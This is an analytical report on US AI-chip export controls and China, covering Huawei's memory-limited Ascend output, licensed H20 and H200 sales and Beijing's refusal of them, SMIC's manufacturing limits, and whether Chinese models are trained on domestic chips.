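Epoch AI also modelled Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone, to see what the company could sustain without foreign parts. This estimate excludes the stockpile, the smuggled memory and the 950PR. Huawei would then make only 240,000 chips in 2026, or about 120,000 H100e. Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times as large.

A company's output of computing power is its usable HBM, in gigabytes, multiplied by the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. Nvidia has 73 times as much HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which together produce the 197-fold gap. The lack of memory is therefore by far the larger part of Huawei's shortfall in 2026.

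| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total computing power | nearly 200-fold | about 100-fold |
| Total memory speed | 71-fold | 32-fold |

By 2028 the two parts are almost equal. The memory gap shrinks because, in the model, CXMT increases its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, with fewer defects. But the processor gap grows. TSMC can already fit about twice as many transistors into a square millimetre as SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%, while Nvidia moves to finer processes and then, in 2028, to stacked processor dies.

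Huawei nevertheless plans for the 970, due in late 2028, to be four times as powerful as the 950. Most of the gain will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Packaging would then matter much more, and the tool controls cover little of it. Packaging failures would also become more expensive, because a bad package wastes all the good dies and memory inside it.

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack processor dies on top of each other, which it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips and does not expect to use stacking in an Ascend chip until 2030. Epoch AI explains this order by calculating how defects affect small and large dies. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies are good, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would be good at the same defect density. If a stack needs two good dies and the manufacturer cannot identify them before stacking, about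 half the phone stacks would work, but fewer than 2% of the large ones.

The nine-fold figure for 2028 is less certain than the trend. It depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in Rubin Ultra, the chip it plans for that year. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but reported figures range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. Giving a chip less memory raises its computing power per gigabyte without making it faster, so part of Nvidia's apparent lead in processors could reflect a shortage of memory. Huawei could also put less memory in each chip, but it would then need more processor dies from SMIC.

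### How the forecasts have held up

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They also expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM, and fewer than it made in 2025 if there was no smuggling.

The first prediction is close to Epoch AI's 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. The second was far too low if Huawei makes 1.5 million chips, which the Wall Street Journal also reported as the company's expectation. The gap is mainly due to the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered such memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. Without the 950PR, Huawei's output would be 750,000 chips, slightly fewer than in 2025. Patel and colleagues were about right on chips with HBM but did not anticipate how Huawei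 would redesign its products.

Epoch AI took its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement about Chinese HBM is not strong confirmation. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, so the main test of Chinese HBM has barely begun.

CXMT has advanced quickly. In December 2024 Rhodium Group judged that no Chinese company could make even HBM2E. Ten months later, CXMT had reportedly sent Huawei samples of HBM3, the next generation, and planned to mass-produce it in 2026. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* put the company three to four years behind its main foreign rivals, with HBM3E to follow in 2027. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT had expected to join the Entity List in 2024 and bought years' worth of tools in advance. BIS left it off the list, so CXMT got the tools and kept its suppliers.

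### How much the memory controls have held back

Patel and colleagues also estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every available processor die. That would be about 4 million H100e, over four times its expected output and more than all the computing power that ChinaTalk counted for China in April.

This is better read as an upper limit, because it assumes that SMIC would devote its advanced production to AI chips and make them with few enough defects. Huawei would also have to obtain 40 million stacks of HBM during a worldwide shortage, bidding against Nvidia. But even a quarter of the difference would be about 800,000 H100e a year, enough to nearly double Huawei's output. China's requests in trade talks also suggest that the shortage is real. In 2025, its negotiators asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM and, according to Patel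 and colleagues, did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

Smuggling is unlikely to make up for the missing memory. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers provided, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. That much memory would cost more than $40 billion, a trade far too large to hide easily.

In an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China's memory makers expand HBM production 18-fold from the end of 2026, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s a year. That is at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, so Huawei would still be far behind. But one year of that production would add at least four times as much computing power as all Chinese developers had in April 2026. Controls on memory could therefore preserve a large American lead into the 2030s without capping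 China's computing power.

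## Licensed sales of the H20 and H200, and Beijing's response

Buying legally from Nvidia would relieve China's chip shortage faster than Huawei can. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the US government blocked the H20, allowed it again for a fee, and then allowed the much more powerful H200. By 2026, Chinese officials were mainly responsible for keeping the chips out.

### From the H20 to the H200

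In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2023 limits. The government's stated reason was that Chinese buyers might use the H20 in a supercomputer or divert it to one, according to Nvidia's securities filing, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The requirement also covered AMD's MI308, and officials said it would last "for the indefinite future".

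The April restriction stopped sales for about three months. In July Nvidia and AMD announced that Washington would let them resume, and in August an official confirmed that the companies would give the government 15% of their revenue from the sales, according to AP's *Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale revenue*. The security argument for restricting the H20 had not changed between April and July, since the chip was still just as useful in a supercomputer.

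Beijing then discouraged purchases. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied there were any. By October Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip, according to the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025).

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Press reports said he had acted partly because of Huawei's progress. John Moolenaar, chair of the House select committee on China, objected that Huawei had illegally obtained the parts behind that progress and that its next chip would be worse, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. He was largely right about the processor dies, most of which had come from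 TSMC, but most of Huawei's Korean memory had been legal to buy at the time.

BIS put the decision into a rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS now reviews license applications case by case instead of presuming a denial. The H200 is well under both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at about 20,900. Unlike the 2022 and 2023 limits, the new ones cover memory speed, but they also allow much faster chips.

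Sellers must certify that the exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States. A laboratory headquartered in the United States must check a representative sample of the chips, as the law firm Willkie explains in *BIS paves the way for chip exports to China* (2026).

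The testing also lets the government collect its payment as a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips enter the United States for testing before they go to China, and they incur a 25% tariff on entry. Trump had first described the charge as a quarter of sales revenue. A tariff is probably easier to defend in court than the 15% arrangement for the H20, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

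### How many chips arrived

Licence figures published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November 2026 show that BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Sellers had applied to ship 3.4 million, though companies that expect rationing may ask for more than they need. About 31% of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

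Some approvals are hard to reconcile with the volume limit. IFP estimated that AMD could export only about 29,600 MI325Xs, because it had sold few of them in the United States. But Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists licences for AMD to sell about 75,000 chips each to ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company Didi. Either AMD's US sales were far higher than outside estimates suggest, or BIS approved more chips than its own rule would let AMD ship.

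Few of the approved chips reached China in the first half of the year. On 22 April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had not sold China a single H200 because, he said, "the Chinese central government has not let them buy the chips" (Kumar and Sahu, *From Chips to LLMs*). Reports disagree about Beijing's policy. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* reports that in January Chinese authorities gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s. *From Chips to LLMs* reports that in the same month Beijing ordered a block on H200 imports and told companies to buy the chip only if necessary. Both could be true if the permission came with conditions.

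The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026) adds in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could buy up to about 100,000 under its American licences but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

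| Stage | Quantity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that sellers applied to ship | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Chips that BIS approved | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Licensed Hopper chips and related products sold to China | $2.4 billion | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| H200s received by several large Chinese companies | about 10,000 each | By November 2026 |

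Nvidia was reportedly offering the H200 to Chinese customers for about $27,000 each. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy at most 89,000 chips, so Nvidia had probably not yet recorded the sale of most of the chips in Hong Kong. Even 89,000 is a tenth of the number BIS had approved.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

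### What analysts expected from open sales

The forecasts of 2025 and early 2026 assumed that China would buy whatever chips the United States allowed. McGuire calculated in December 2025 that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power from them than it could produce domestically in any year until 2028 or 2029. If four Chinese companies split the chips equally, each could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

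McGuire's claim holds even with generous figures for Chinese production. He assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, and four million 950s in 2027. By Epoch AI's ratings, those chips equal about 1.3 million H100e in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, compared with 3 million H100e for three million H200s. Epoch AI's own estimate for Huawei in 2026 is lower, at 880,000.

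The number of H200s is the weaker assumption. McGuire wrote before BIS published its volume limit. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the limit would allow between about 800,000 and one million chips. IFP says a million H200s would have about four times the computing power of the chips China could make in 2026. By Epoch AI's later estimate, they would have only slightly more than Huawei's output, because Huawei found a way to make half its chips without high-bandwidth memory.

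McGuire also expected the sales to help Chinese laboratories close the gap with American models. Three million H200s would roughly double the computing power available to Chinese developers, which ChinaTalk estimated at 2.8 million H100e in April 2026. If effective compute at the frontier grows 13-fold a year, that increase equals about three and a half months of progress, or half of a seven-month lag.

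In an October 2025 report, IFP examined the B30A, a proposed Blackwell chip for China with half the processors and memory of the B300 at about half the price. A Chinese laboratory could compensate by buying twice as many chips. IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only 20% more than an equally powerful one built from B300s.

It then compared how much new computing power each country would gain in 2026. American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies 167,000. If no American chips reached China and US customers bought three quarters of American production, the United States would gain the equivalent of 5.17 million B300s, or 31 times as much as China. If China instead bought 26% of Nvidia's chips, the share it bought before the controls, the United States would gain less than four times as much as China.

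The 31-fold figure holds only if the ban is perfectly enforced. In another of IFP's scenarios, smugglers take 4% of American production and the ratio falls to between 11 and 12. Smuggling at that level would remove most of the advantage even if Nvidia sold no B30As. The report also leaves rented chips out of China's total. Trump declined to approve the B30A, and its TPP exceeds the limit in the January rule.

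In March 2026 IFP examined whether selling chips to China would leave fewer for American customers, considering chips Nvidia already had separately from those it would have to make. Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s in late 2025, and few customers outside China were buying them. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. IFP found only weak evidence that exporting the H200s in stock would deprive Americans of chips, though some American customers might have bought them at the price offered to China.

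New H200s are different because they use scarce memory. Each one needs six stacks, while a B200 needs eight of the same kind. If memory makers cannot increase production, every 100,000 H200s made for China would mean 75,000 fewer B200s. A B200 has more than twice the processing power of an H200, so Americans would lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

That is an upper limit, because it assumes that the supply of memory cannot grow. But Nvidia's behaviour supports the basic point. It made about 250,000 H200s in early 2026, then reportedly moved factory capacity to its next generation of chips while it waited for Beijing's approval. If those 250,000 are among the chips in Hong Kong, making them left fewer chips for American customers without supplying any to Chinese ones.

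### Why Beijing turned chips away

Beijing's refusal is puzzling if a lack of chips holds China back. Chinese companies wanted the H200. In early 2026 Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and possibly others to comment on the conditions the US government planned to attach to the licences, and they sent back edits, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. At Nvidia's reported price, the eight chips would have cost about $216,000. Beijing caused some of that premium by holding back 600,000 of the chips.

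The shortage hurts the companies directly, while the government also has to think about where China will get chips in ten years. The immediate loss to the country as a whole is modest, because the chips in Hong Kong would add about a fifth to the computing power available to Chinese developers, equivalent to less than a month of progress at the frontier. A government could believe that chips matter a great deal and still accept that delay for something it valued more.

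Beijing may want to protect Huawei's market. Huawei already sells all the AI chips it can make, so imports would take few of its sales today. But Huawei could lose customers later if Chinese companies kept writing their software for Nvidia chips. Beijing's reported instructions fit this motive well. In July 2026, according to The Information, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for running models. Chinese chips are worst at training, so Beijing was letting in roughly what Huawei could not replace and reserving the rest of the market for domestic suppliers.

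Fear of depending on American chips would lead to much the same policy. Washington had reversed itself on the H20 twice in four months, so a company that built its services on them could not be sure of getting more. Nvidia's unexplained halt in November 2026 can only have strengthened that fear.

Fear of tampering explains less of Beijing's response. Chinese officials let the country's largest internet companies have about 10,000 chips each, which they should not have done if they believed the chips contained backdoors. A university with close ties to the Chinese military also bought H200s in October 2026, despite being on a US blacklist. The accusation against the H20 was still useful to Beijing, because it gave companies a reason to avoid the chip and warned Nvidia against adding the location checks that American lawmakers wanted.

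In December 2025 McGuire favored a third explanation, calling China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington did offer the H200 after Beijing refused the H20, which supports his view, but Beijing then refused most of the H200s as well. It might have been holding out for Blackwell, though the same could be said of its refusing any chip. IFP had predicted in October 2025 that Beijing's restrictions would be brief or become narrower if it cared about falling further behind. A year later Beijing had narrowed them only slightly.

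In the 2025 trade talks, China asked for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which would help Huawei make more chips. Importing more H200s would create competition for those chips. If Beijing had simply wanted as much computing power as possible, it would have taken both the memory and the H200s.

Beijing could also refuse more easily because Chinese companies had other sources. By the end of 2026 they may have been renting about 1.1 million H100e abroad, nearly twice the amount waiting in Hong Kong. According to James, companies could own H200s if they kept most of them outside the mainland. This suggests that officials objected less to Chinese companies using American chips than to China's own data centres depending on them.

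Chinese companies are also turning to ordinary graphics cards for computing power. The RTX Pro 5500, a desktop chip that Nvidia announced in September 2026, complies with the export rules. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips* reports that Chinese companies have ordered more than 10 million, although Nvidia plans to make only 6 million over the next one to two years. ByteDance and others found in early tests that large clusters of the cards can pre-train small models. The card has little memory, and Beijing may restrict it too.

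These explanations can all be partly right, but protecting domestic suppliers and avoiding dependence fit the details best. Beijing's response to the American limits on foreign rental could show how much its other sources of chips mattered. If it releases the H200s in Hong Kong once companies start losing rented chips, it was probably relying on those rentals when it turned the H200s away. If it leaves them there, it is willing to give up more for self-sufficiency than it has so far.

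US rules kept the H200 out of China until December 2025, but Chinese rules did so for most of 2026. Beijing is therefore responsible for part of the shortage, and any delay to Chinese models from a lack of H200s in that period is not evidence that the American controls work.

### Controls as a bargaining counter

Until 2025, the United States refused to negotiate with China over export controls, on the grounds that they protected national security. In July 2025, Lutnick said the renewed H20 sales were linked to an agreement with China on rare earth magnets, which carmakers and arms manufacturers need. When the 15% revenue share came to light in August, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, objected that "chip export controls aren't bargaining chips".

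The United States and China used export controls against each other in the autumn of 2025. In October, China announced rare-earth controls within two weeks of the BIS rule on subsidiaries, and in November each government suspended its measure. A month later, Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China.

Trading away an export control for a supply of magnets can make sense, because magnets also have military value. But a concession is worth less if the other side doesn't much want it. China had asked for memory, but the United States offered H200s, and China then declined to import most of them. Each policy reversal also gives Chinese buyers another reason to stockpile and Chinese officials another reason to distrust American suppliers.

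China's hold over rare earths also limits how far Washington can tighten the rules. In November 2026, days after BIS announced its limits on foreign rental, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, said Beijing needed to keep negotiating and hold off on reimposing its rare-earth controls, a step that would destroy the truce. The rental limits took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

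## Whether the controls sped up China's move to its own chips

Beijing kept more of the Chinese market for Huawei by turning away most of the H200s that Washington had approved. Critics of the controls say Washington had already begun this shift by driving Chinese companies to the suppliers it most wanted to hold back. Testing that claim means comparing China's chip industry with what it would have been if Nvidia had remained free to sell there.

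### A policy older than the controls

According to Asia Society, China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014 and has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019. In 2022 its successor, the 910B, was about a third as fast as Nvidia's H100 and cost about a third as much, so it offered about as much computing power per dollar, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Yet before the controls Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market.

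Eight years of state support and three years of Ascend chips had therefore not persuaded most private companies to switch from Nvidia. Critics can fairly say that the controls gave these companies a reason to switch, which Beijing's policy had not done.

Older kinds of chips are a useful comparison because Chinese factories have been freer to buy foreign tools to make them. In December 2024, Rhodium Group expected China to add more capacity for these chips over the next few years than the rest of the world combined. Beijing evidently pursues self-sufficiency even where foreigners are willing to sell, though fear of future controls may have added to the spending. Rhodium Group itself concluded that the controls had accelerated China's campaign.

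### What buyers did after each rule

If the controls changed buyers' behaviour, purchases should have shifted as the rules tightened.

| Period | Nvidia's position under the rules | What happened in China |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | Free to sell its best chips | Nvidia had about 90% of the market |
| 2024 | Could sell the H20 without a licence | Nvidia delivered about a million chips; Huawei made 200,000 to 507,000 |
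| May 2025 | Needed a licence for the H20 | Huang put Nvidia's share at 50% |
| October 2025 | Could sell the H20 for a fee, but Beijing had banned purchases | Huang put Nvidia's share at zero |

Chinese companies were reluctant to buy Huawei's chips in 2024. They bought at least twice as many Nvidia chips as Huawei made, even though Huawei's 910B does 16-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as Nvidia's H20. The H20 has faster memory and much better software. Supply also mattered, because Huawei was reportedly struggling to fill orders from large customers such as Baidu.

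Nvidia's market share in China fell most in 2025, when Washington restricted the H20 and Beijing then banned purchases of it. The two steps came too close together for market figures to separate their effects. But Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips when Washington allowed sales again, so Beijing's restrictions must explain part of the fall.

Market share is also a poor measure of how fast the Chinese industry grew. Kumar and Sahu report that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from under 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. If Chinese companies sell 200,000 chips and Nvidia sells 1.8 million, the domestic share is 10%. If a new rule then cuts Nvidia's sales to 300,000, the domestic share rises to 40% even though Chinese companies sell no more chips than before. Huawei's output did grow, but it relied heavily on processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

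Comparing companies under different rules is more informative. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu (Z.ai) on the Entity List for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research, according to Malay Mail's *US blacklist hits Chinese and Singapore firms over AI research* (2025). But Alibaba and ByteDance later received licences for the H200.

Zhipu has since committed unusually heavily to domestic hardware. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Zhipu had finished building a one-gigawatt data centre for Chinese chips only and had begun to use part of it. Xataka's *La startup china de IA que lanzó el sorprendente modelo GLM-5.2* attributes the decision to the Entity List and reports that Zhipu had installed at least 10,000 chips. At the power use of Huawei's Horinger site, 10,000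 chips would draw about 15 megawatts, less than 2% of the data centre's capacity.

The listing therefore seems to have changed what Zhipu buys. But companies that could still get American licences have also moved some of their work to Chinese chips, so the controls cannot be the only cause.

### What SMIC can make without the best machines

Extra orders help Huawei only if its foundry, SMIC, can fill them. Lithography machines print a chip's pattern with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. ASML's EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, but SMIC has to use older machines that work at 193 nanometres.

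SMIC gets round this limit with multiple patterning, which builds one dense layer from several coarser patterns. For example, interleaving two sets of lines spaced 80 nanometres apart leaves a line every 40 nanometres. Each pass must line up with the last to within a few nanometres. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process Nvidia is using for its Rubin chips.

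SMIC's reported yields, the share of chips that work, are low. Blablová and Rahman put its yield for 7-nanometre chips below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. For SMIC's 5-nanometre process, Kumar and Sahu report a yield of about 20%, while Asia Society reports a yield one-third of TSMC's and a cost 40% to 50% higher. If that cost is per wafer, each working chip would cost more than four times as much as TSMC's. These figures are rough because yield depends on die size and how mature the process is.

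SMIC also has little spare capacity. Its most advanced stable process was running at more than 93% of capacity in mid-2026, according to Xataka. The controls on manufacturing therefore make it harder for Huawei to supply the customers it gains from the controls on chips.

Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain limited to processes equivalent to 5 nanometres until at least 2030, because it doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before then. That forecast would be wrong if Huawei met its reported target of mass-producing EUV machines in 2027.

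### The rush to buy tools

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools since October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands announced their own limits in 2023. Chinese factories responded by buying the best machines they could still get. Rhodium Group found that the average price of a lithography machine imported into China more than tripled between early 2022 and early 2024. Worldwide, the average price of ASML's non-EUV machines rose by only about 20%, so Chinese buyers must have switched to more advanced models.

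Average prices peaked in late 2023 and then levelled off, which suggests that the Japanese and Dutch limits had some effect. But China's purchases stayed high, at $38 billion from the five leading toolmakers in 2024.

Some buyers exploited the rules' distinction between advanced and older chips. They ordered tools for a plant that officially made older chips but was connected to an advanced plant next door by a "wafer bridge" that carried silicon between them. In December 2024 BIS told sellers to treat such a connection as a warning sign.

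The same rule restricted a wider range of tools and spare parts for 16 factories and research centres linked to Huawei and SMIC. It also covered some foreign-made tools if they contained even one American chip, but exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that were expected to impose equivalent controls. According to Rhodium Group, Washington was betting that without foreign engineers and parts to maintain them, the machines SMIC already had would produce fewer and fewer working chips.

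There is no sign yet of such a collapse. SMIC's advanced lines were nearly full in 2026, and Huawei expected to make almost twice as many AI chips as in 2025. The tool controls seem to have limited the quality of SMIC's chips more than the quantity. SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips in 2022, and Epoch AI still classes SMIC's best mass-production process as 7-nanometre.

The controls may have backfired more clearly among Chinese toolmakers. Every Chinese tool that works well enough makes future controls less effective. Combined sales of the five largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew at an annual rate of at least 30% in each of the nine quarters before Rhodium Group's report, roughly the period since the controls began. But foreign toolmakers also had record sales in China during that time, so some of the growth came from China's factory building. Rhodium Group judged that even the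 strongest Chinese toolmakers were significantly behind the best foreign ones.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

A leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be the strongest evidence of a Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first reported exception was Spark 3.5, which the Chinese company iFlytek released in January 2024.

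Zhipu's GLM-5, released in February 2026, is the most cited case since then. Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, an article on a site where developers share models, credits Reuters with the claim that Zhipu trained the model entirely on Ascend chips. Brookings used a similar claim to argue for looser controls. The claim may have started with Zhipu's launch statement, which mentioned Chinese chips for inference.

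In its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu describes adapting the model to run on seven families of Chinese chips, including Ascend. It does not name a chipmaker in its account of the training infrastructure. During reinforcement learning, the team tried a CUDA version of one operation and found that it made training unstable. This suggests that Zhipu used Nvidia chips, because CUDA code normally runs on them, although some Chinese chips can run converted versions.

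Zhipu could in principle have trained GLM-5 on Ascend chips. The model uses 40 billion parameters per token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Eight thousand Ascend 910Cs running at a quarter of their peak speed could do that in less than two months.

Later evidence makes this unlikely. The newest Zhipu model in DePue's fingerprint study matched Nvidia's Hopper chips. In December 2026 CNN reported that Zhipu appeared to rely heavily on Nvidia chips for training, according to World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*. CNN drew on research by Tesari, a Houston intelligence company, which found close ties between Zhipu and Capital Online, a Chinese cloud company that gets most of its chips from Nvidia. CNN checked the findings against Chinese company records and press reports, according to UDN's *CNN：中企名列美國黑名單 疑仍靠輝達晶片訓練AI模型*.

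Zhipu said in its share prospectus that it had bought no restricted Nvidia chips since August 2023. That could be true even if Zhipu trains on Nvidia hardware, because it could rent chips or use older ones. CNN did not establish which Nvidia chips were involved or whether Zhipu had obtained them legally. Xataka reports that Zhipu trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Ascend chips, but this claim should be treated with the same caution.

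The food-delivery company Meituan has a stronger case. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Meituan finished training LongCat-2.0 in June 2026 on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. That is about twice as many chips as OpenAI used for GPT-4. If the report is right, Chinese chips can train a large model from start to finish. But the number of chips does not show how fast they were, how often they failed or what the run cost.

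China Telecom, a state-owned operator, offered more evidence than most developers. For three days in late November 2026, it livestreamed the status of more than 8,000 Ascend chips as they trained a model. It then released Xing4.1-Preview, which it reportedly trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. China Telecom and Huawei changed the model's design to suit the chips and raised training speed by 15% to 30%. The model uses about 17 billion parameters per token, less than half as many as GLM-5.

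Smaller projects also need a lot of help from the chipmaker. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) states that training the image generator on 224 accelerators from the Chinese company Hygon took substantial software engineering with the hardware supplier's staff.

DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia, Epoch AI reports. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was training its next major model on thousands of smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. Blackwell chips have circuits that speed up sparse attention, which DeepSeek uses to process long texts with less computation. Nvidia said it had no evidence of the hidden data centres described in The Information's story.

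Kumar and Sahu cite sources who thought DeepSeek had trained V4 on both H800s and Ascend 910Cs, but the Blackwell fingerprints in V4 make that doubtful. Kimi K3.1-Pro, the highest-scoring Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index in late November 2026, also has a Blackwell fingerprint. Chinese chips can now train large models, but China's leading developers still seem to prefer Nvidia chips for their flagship models.

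### Why serving users is easier

Chinese chips have advanced much further in running finished models than in training them. In training, one faulty chip can hold up thousands of others. Answering a user's request takes far fewer chips, and a failure affects only some users. A finished model's design is also fixed, so engineers can tune a limited set of operations for one type of chip.

When tuning GLM-5, for example, Zhipu's engineers stored most of the model's experts as 4-bit numbers so that the whole model would fit on one Ascend server. They also combined 13 small operations into one, which reduced the time the chip spent moving data. Zhipu says these changes and others halved the cost of serving long texts.

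Zhipu later put GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, on more than 100,000 Chinese chips. According to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*, the company said its cost per token was comparable to using mainstream Nvidia chips. It did not name the chip suppliers. The claim would be much weaker if "mainstream" referred to the H20 rather than Blackwell.

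DeepSeek has also returned to Huawei for this kind of work. It prepared V4 to run on Ascend chips, and on 1 December 2026 it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve models on them. Chi and Xu report that the system handled prompts averaging 98,000 tokens and produced 138 tokens a second for each user. Each chip generated about $17.60 an hour in revenue at off-peak prices.

Serving users on Chinese chips can also help companies train better models, because it frees Nvidia chips for training. ByteDance and Tencent have both said they plan to divide their work this way.

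### CUDA and CANN

Software explains much of the difference between training and serving. Nvidia's CUDA, introduced in 2007, includes compilers, which turn a programmer's code into instructions for the chip, and libraries of tested routines for common calculations. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came more than a decade later, and developers complain of crashes, bugs and poor documentation. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their code from CUDA.

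Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips could help Huawei improve its CANN software and its chips by using them and exposing their faults. Epoch AI explains that Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI companies pushed it to its limits and found faults, which Nvidia then fixed in its software and its next chips. Chinese developers also publish much of their code, so one company's solution can help the others.

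Huawei is making it easier to switch to its chips. It has published many parts of CANN and connected it to widely used AI software. It also gave the Ascend 950 hardware support for the way CUDA programs organise parallel calculations, although this used scarce space on a die it was otherwise shrinking.

DeepInfer and China Telecom's faster training are signs that this process has begun. But leading developers still use Nvidia for most of their hardest training, so Huawei learns least about the work its software handles worst. Smuggling and foreign rental have let these developers avoid CANN, which has slowed its improvement. The limits on foreign rental make Nvidia chips harder to get, which hurts Chinese developers in the short term but could help Huawei's software improve.

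### How each side might read the facts in 2030

If by 2030 Huawei were making the equivalent of 12 million H100s a year, the low end of Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, and most Chinese companies were training their models on Ascend chips, critics of the controls would say that the US government had created this competitor. Private companies avoided Huawei's AI chips before 2022, but afterwards they had to buy them, deal with their faults and help fix them.

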